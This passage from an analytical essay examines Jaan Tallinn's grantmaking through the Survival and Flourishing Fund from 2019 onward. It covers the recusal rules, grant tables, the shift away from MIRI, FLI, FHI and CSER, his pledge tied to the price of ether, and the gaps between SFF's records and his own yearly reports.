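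SFF handles such cases through recusal. In Mowshowitz's round, the recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or fund the applicant. Someone who had helped with an earlier round also recalled policies on disclosure and conflicts, so similar rules probably covered the round that funded Critch.

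A recusal costs an applicant less money when other recommenders also favor it. If A has to recuse from project X in the example above, A gives to Y on both turns, B gives to Z on both turns, and X falls from $200,000 to nothing. If B had also favored X, X would have lost much less. Mowshowitz said that other recommenders often made up for a recusal, but he believed that his own had cost Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong, a decent amount of money.

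The rule fits a conflict like Oliver Habryka's fairly well. Habryka was a recommender in both rounds of 2021 and helped run the Long-Term Future Fund. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reported that the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. In the second round, the fund got $1,417,000, the largest grant of the round. If Habryka recused himself, other people decided that the fund deserved the money. SFF's grant lists don't show which recommender's share paid for a grant, so outsiders can't confirm that he did.

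The recusal rule is a weaker defense in Critch's case, because it restricts only recommenders and he may not have been one. SFF named four of the six recommenders in his round (Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Habryka and Adam Marblestone), and the other two stayed anonymous. If Critch was one of those two, the rule should have kept him from funding himself. Otherwise it didn't apply to him, and the six were judging a request from someone who had helped build the system they were using. They may also have hoped to be invited back, which Mowshowitz listed among the pressures on recommenders.

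In SFF's defense, any of the six could have vetoed the endorsement of Critch's grant, and none did, since it appears on the list. SFF also published the grant under his name. Tallinn knew Critch's roles and could have paid for the research without consulting anyone. If the arrangement was unfair, it was unfair to the other applicants, who were competing with a designer of the process for the same money.

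## What the grant table and yearly totals show, 2019 to 2022

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a table of the grants it has recommended since 2019, with the round, donor, recipient, amount and purpose of each. It is the first record of Tallinn's giving that allows a year-by-year count. By donor, the amounts add up as follows:

| Year | SFF's own fund | Tallinn | Jed McCaleb | Other donors | Rows naming Tallinn |
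| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $1.80 million | | | | 0 |
| 2020 | $1.08 million | $3.63 million | $0.50 million | $0.22 million | 29 |
| 2021 | | $18.37 million | $0.49 million | $0.50 million | 44 |
| 2022 | | $18.22 million | | | 60 |

The two rounds of 2019 came to $880,000 and $920,000. Much of this money came from Tallinn, because SFF had started with the roughly $2 million he gave through BERI. But SFF's fund paid out $2.88 million over 2019 and 2020, so it must have had other income. The sums of Tallinn's funding below therefore include only the rows that name him.

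Tallinn supplied two-thirds of the money in 2020 and all of it in 2022. His total giving grew fivefold between 2020 and 2021 while the number of grants in the table grew by half, so the average grant rose from $125,000 to $418,000. In 2022 he gave about the same amount to more recipients, and the average fell to $304,000.

### The four early institutes

MIRI, FLI, FHI and CSER received about a third of Tallinn's SFF money in 2020 and none of it two years later.

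| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $823,000 | 0 | 0 |
| FLI | $377,000 | 0 | 0 |
| FHI | $30,000 | $731,000 | 0 |
| CSER | $20,000 | $182,000 | 0 |
| Total | $1,250,000 | $913,000 | 0 |
| Share of Tallinn's rows | 34% | 5% | 0% |

These figures include programs inside the institutes and BERI's collaborations with CSER and FHI. They leave out AI Impacts, a research group that MIRI hosts, although MIRI receives the money on its behalf. Including AI Impacts would make the shares 36%, 6% and 3%. The figures follow SFF in counting the Centre for the Governance of AI as part of FHI in the first half of 2021 and separately in the second half. Counting its second-half $591,000 toward FHI as well would raise the 2021 share to 8%, but the decline is large under any of these rules.

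The four institutes' share fell from 34% in 2020 to 5% in 2021 mostly because the total grew. Their funding fell by only about a quarter, and if it had stayed at $1.25 million, their share would still have dropped to 7%. Starting from 2020 may also exaggerate the decline, since the four received just 12% of the 2019 grants. Growth in the total does not explain why they received nothing in 2022.

The most likely explanation for MIRI and FLI is that they no longer needed the money. In May 2021 MIRI announced cryptocurrency gifts worth about $20 million, most of it from an anonymous donor and the rest from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin also gave FLI cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million. By 2023 FLI was funding grants in SFF's rounds alongside Tallinn.

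Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 onward. All of the $731,000 for FHI in 2021 went to BERI, which could spend it for FHI's benefit without passing it through the university.

An institute might also not have applied. When a LessWrong commenter asked why the Longevity Research Institute had stopped receiving SFF grants, Tallinn said he believed it hadn't applied to the more recent rounds. SFF doesn't list unsuccessful applicants in its grant table, so a missing name could mean either a rejection or no application. Tallinn may also have supported some of the four outside SFF in 2022.

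### Newer recipients

The largest grant to any organization in these four years was $2,179,000 to the Alignment Research Center in the second half of 2022. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, founded the center to work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs experiments on the same problem, received $1,274,000 in the first half of that year, the most of any applicant in that round. Alpenglow, a British policy group later known as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received $2.8 million over three rounds.

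Tallinn's Bay Area circle still received large grants even as MIRI dropped out of the grant table. In 2021 the Center for Applied Rationality received $2.64 million for itself, LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, nearly three times what the four early institutes received combined. The decline in those institutes' funding therefore doesn't show that Tallinn had stopped funding the network he met through Yudkowsky.

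The table also offers a partial test of Tallinn's rule of giving seed money first and more to groups that last. Several recipients fit it:

- AI Impacts got $40,000 from him in 2020, $221,000 in 2021 and $546,000 in 2022.
- The Topos Institute went from $151,000 in 2020 to $1,050,000 over the two rounds of 2022.
- The Long-Term Future Fund's second grant of 2021 was about twice its first.

Some other recipients seem to have received grants in only one round, as the rule predicts. Leverage Research, a research group in Tallinn's Bay Area network, got $80,000 in 2020, and the education company Expii got $347,000 in 2021.

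But the largest newcomers don't fit the rule. The Alignment Research Center, Redwood, Alpenglow and David Krueger's AI research group at Cambridge each received around a million dollars or more in their first SFF grant. Tallinn may have given some of them smaller sums earlier, outside SFF. If he didn't, the rule no longer described his largest grants by 2021, perhaps because the recommenders were choosing most of the grants by then.

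### How much of the money was for AI risk

SFF describes its purpose as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which covers a lot more than AI. The $920,000 round at the end of 2019 is small enough to sort by hand:

| Main work | Recipients | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly AI | AI Impacts, Ought, Modeling Cooperation, a conference on AI and ethics | $240,000 | 26% |
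| Other or mixed catastrophic risks | CSER, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $90,000 | 10% |
| Training and careers | Center for Applied Rationality, 80,000 Hours | $190,000 | 21% |
| Other causes | Longevity Research Institute, a meditation project, Charter Cities Institute, Earth Law Center | $350,000 | 38% |
| Unclear | Median Group | $50,000 | 5% |

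Some of these choices are debatable, because CSER works on AI among other dangers and 80,000 Hours steers people toward AI safety jobs. But even if every row outside "other causes" counted as AI money, 38% of the round would still have gone to things like longevity research and meditation. The previous round funded no such causes, so they made up 19% of the 2019 total. A year's SFF total is therefore a poor measure of spending on AI risk.

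The same caution applies to the years with larger totals. In 2022 Tallinn's money also went to Pronatalist.org ($482,000), the Center for Election Science ($437,000) and the Cave Exploration Society ($20,000). These grants are weak evidence of what Tallinn wanted, because SFF's recommenders may support applications outside his stated priorities.

As the cave grant shows, the table does not always list the sums the recommenders chose. In its announcement for the first round of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) explains that some applicants had received "speculation grants" before the recommenders finished. If a speculation grant was larger than the sum the recommenders later arrived at, it replaced that sum. The recommenders' figure for the cavers was $5,000. For five small recipients in that round, the recommenders' figures totaled $35,000, but the table lists $170,000. The announcement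 also marks the Earth Law Center's $100,000 with an asterisk, meaning that one recommender publicly disowned the grant. The main table omits this warning.

### A pledge tied to the price of ether

Tallinn's own yearly totals supplement SFF's table. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he committed to making "endpoint grants" each year from 2020 through 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Endpoint grants are his term for money that reaches an organization doing the work. Each spring he posted an overview on LessWrong with the previous year's result.

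For 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so he had to give at least 20,000 × $718.11, or $14.4 million. He reported giving $22 million, including $1.9 million to organizations that choose further recipients, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. He noted that some of this $1.9 million probably shouldn't count as endpoint grants. Excluding all of it, he gave $20.1 million, 40% more than he had promised.

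Using the lowest price makes the pledge easier to keep. If Tallinn had sold ether at $3,000, as he could have for much of 2021, he would have needed about 4,800 coins to raise the $14.4 million, rather than 20,000. Using the lowest price also protects him from a crash. The lowest price so far can fall but not rise during the year, so the amount calculated in January is the most he can owe.

Tallinn gives the later figures in *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*, *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. The last column below gives his part of the SFF table for comparison.

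| Year | Lowest ether price | Promised minimum | Reported total | In SFF's table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | | about $2 million | $4.3 million | $3.6 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $18.4 million |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million | $18.2 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million | at most $29.7 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million | $39.2 million |

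The 2020 minimum is an estimate based on Tallinn's remark that he had exceeded it by about a factor of two. Over the five years, he reported giving about $144 million, compared with the roughly $102 million he had promised.

The pledge probably explains much of the jump in his giving in 2021, when the minimum rose about sevenfold. It also raised his giving in 2022, even though ether lost about two-thirds of its value that year. Ether's lowest price was still higher than in 2021, so Tallinn owed more while his coins were worth less. He gave only 16% more than the minimum, the smallest margin of the five years.

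### Why the two records differ

In each of the first three years, Tallinn's rows in SFF's table add up to about four-fifths of the giving he reported. The most obvious reason is that he also gave outside SFF. For example, a reader's ranking of his 2023 gifts, posted under his 2023 overview, lists $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation first, and the foundation has no row in the table. Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear on SFF's page. That seems too high for 2020 to 2022, unless he was including giving that he left out of the overviews. He did mention leaving a substantial charitable project out of the 2021 overview, and said he might report it in a later year.

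The dates also differ, since SFF lists grants by round and Tallinn seems to have counted them by when he paid. In the 2021 rounds, SFF recommended $2.79 million of his money for the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another regranter. Yet he put his 2021 total for those two funds and two other regranters at only $1.9 million. He must have paid some of the second-round money in another year or not at all.

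The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists recommended grants, which may not all have been paid. Its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* warns that some grants might not happen if they prove too difficult to arrange, and that others might be added to the list later.

The donor column is unreliable for 2023. Vipul Naik pointed out in a comment on *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (2023) that SFF had not separated Tallinn's money from FLI's. For example, the table lists $3,247,000 from Tallinn to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, but the ranking of his gifts lists $1,846,000. FLI probably paid the other $1.4 million. The 2023 figure above is therefore only an upper limit.

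Overheads also affect the yearly totals slightly. The $23 million for 2022 and $44 million for 2023 include administrative costs, and the 2023 figure also includes software development. The $51 million for 2024 leaves out $2 million of such costs.

The table is the better source on who received the money that went through SFF, and the overviews are better on how much Tallinn gave. Neither is an audit, and the two aren't independent, since most of the grants Tallinn added up had come through SFF.

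### What lasted after 2022

The first three yearly overviews can't test whether Tallinn's early giving set the pattern for his later giving, because they cover 2020 to 2022 and mostly describe the same grants as the table. The years from 2023 on are a fairer test.

Three practices persisted. Tallinn kept funding many organizations at once, with 80 rows in the main round of 2024 and 88 in 2025. Nearly all the grants were still for general support, meaning that recipients could spend them on any of their work, though the label was always loose and in 2020 covered $30,000 for one person's master's degree in mental health. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also still used outside assessors. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes twelve of them in three tracks, with Tallinn as the only funder. The first round of 2022 had five assessors.

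One of these habits, the use of outside assessors, began only with SFF's first rounds. Tallinn had chosen the gifts to the four early institutes himself.

In 2025, SFF began to offer matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Tallinn's first large gifts to MIRI had also gone into matching funds. He called the new pledges an experiment to get applicants to fundraise more widely, because SFF's money had become "ridiculously contested". MIRI's whole award that year was a matching pledge of $1,607,000. Two of the recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI, so SFF's recusal rule should have kept them out of that decision.

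The biggest departure came in 2024, when SFF's Initiative Committee recommended 28 grants outside the rounds, totalling $16.6 million of Tallinn's money, or about 42% of everything listed for him that year. The average grant was $593,000, against $248,000 in the main round. The largest, $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, was more than all of Tallinn's listed 2020 grants combined. Tallinn had anticipated the need in April 2022, when he wrote that if the price of ether held up, the S-process alone couldn't handle the amount he would have to give.

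The mix of recipients also changed. In 2018 Tallinn said he supported nonprofits almost exclusively, but in 2024 he also funded companies such as TamperSec and Amodo Design, in a grant round for work on building controls into AI chips. His support for campaigning grew too. When a reader of his 2023 overview suggested a way to help policy work, Tallinn replied that the top priority should be to slow down the "extinction race" quickly. In 2026 SFF recommended that he give $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

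That 2026 round was the largest so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected it to distribute $63.64 million, after estimating $14 million to $28 million. The table lists $25.1 million from Tallinn, $9.0 million in matching pledges and $29.0 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn had shared earlier rounds with McCaleb and with FLI, but McCaleb's half a million dollars a year was small compared with Tallinn's giving. Excluding matching pledges, Moskovitz gave more than Tallinn, and the two sometimes gave very different amounts to the same organization. Lightcone got $3,011,000 from Moskovitz and $178,000 from Tallinn, while Oath Technologies got $2,732,000 from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz.

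With a second large donor in the rounds, SFF's totals no longer track Tallinn's giving, and he seems to have stopped publishing his own. He posted an overview each April or May from 2021 to 2025, but does not appear to have posted one covering 2025. The pledge had ended by then, so he had no minimum to report against. Early in 2025 he said he would put at least $10 million into that year's round, and SFF's table lists $24.9 million for him, before matching pledges.
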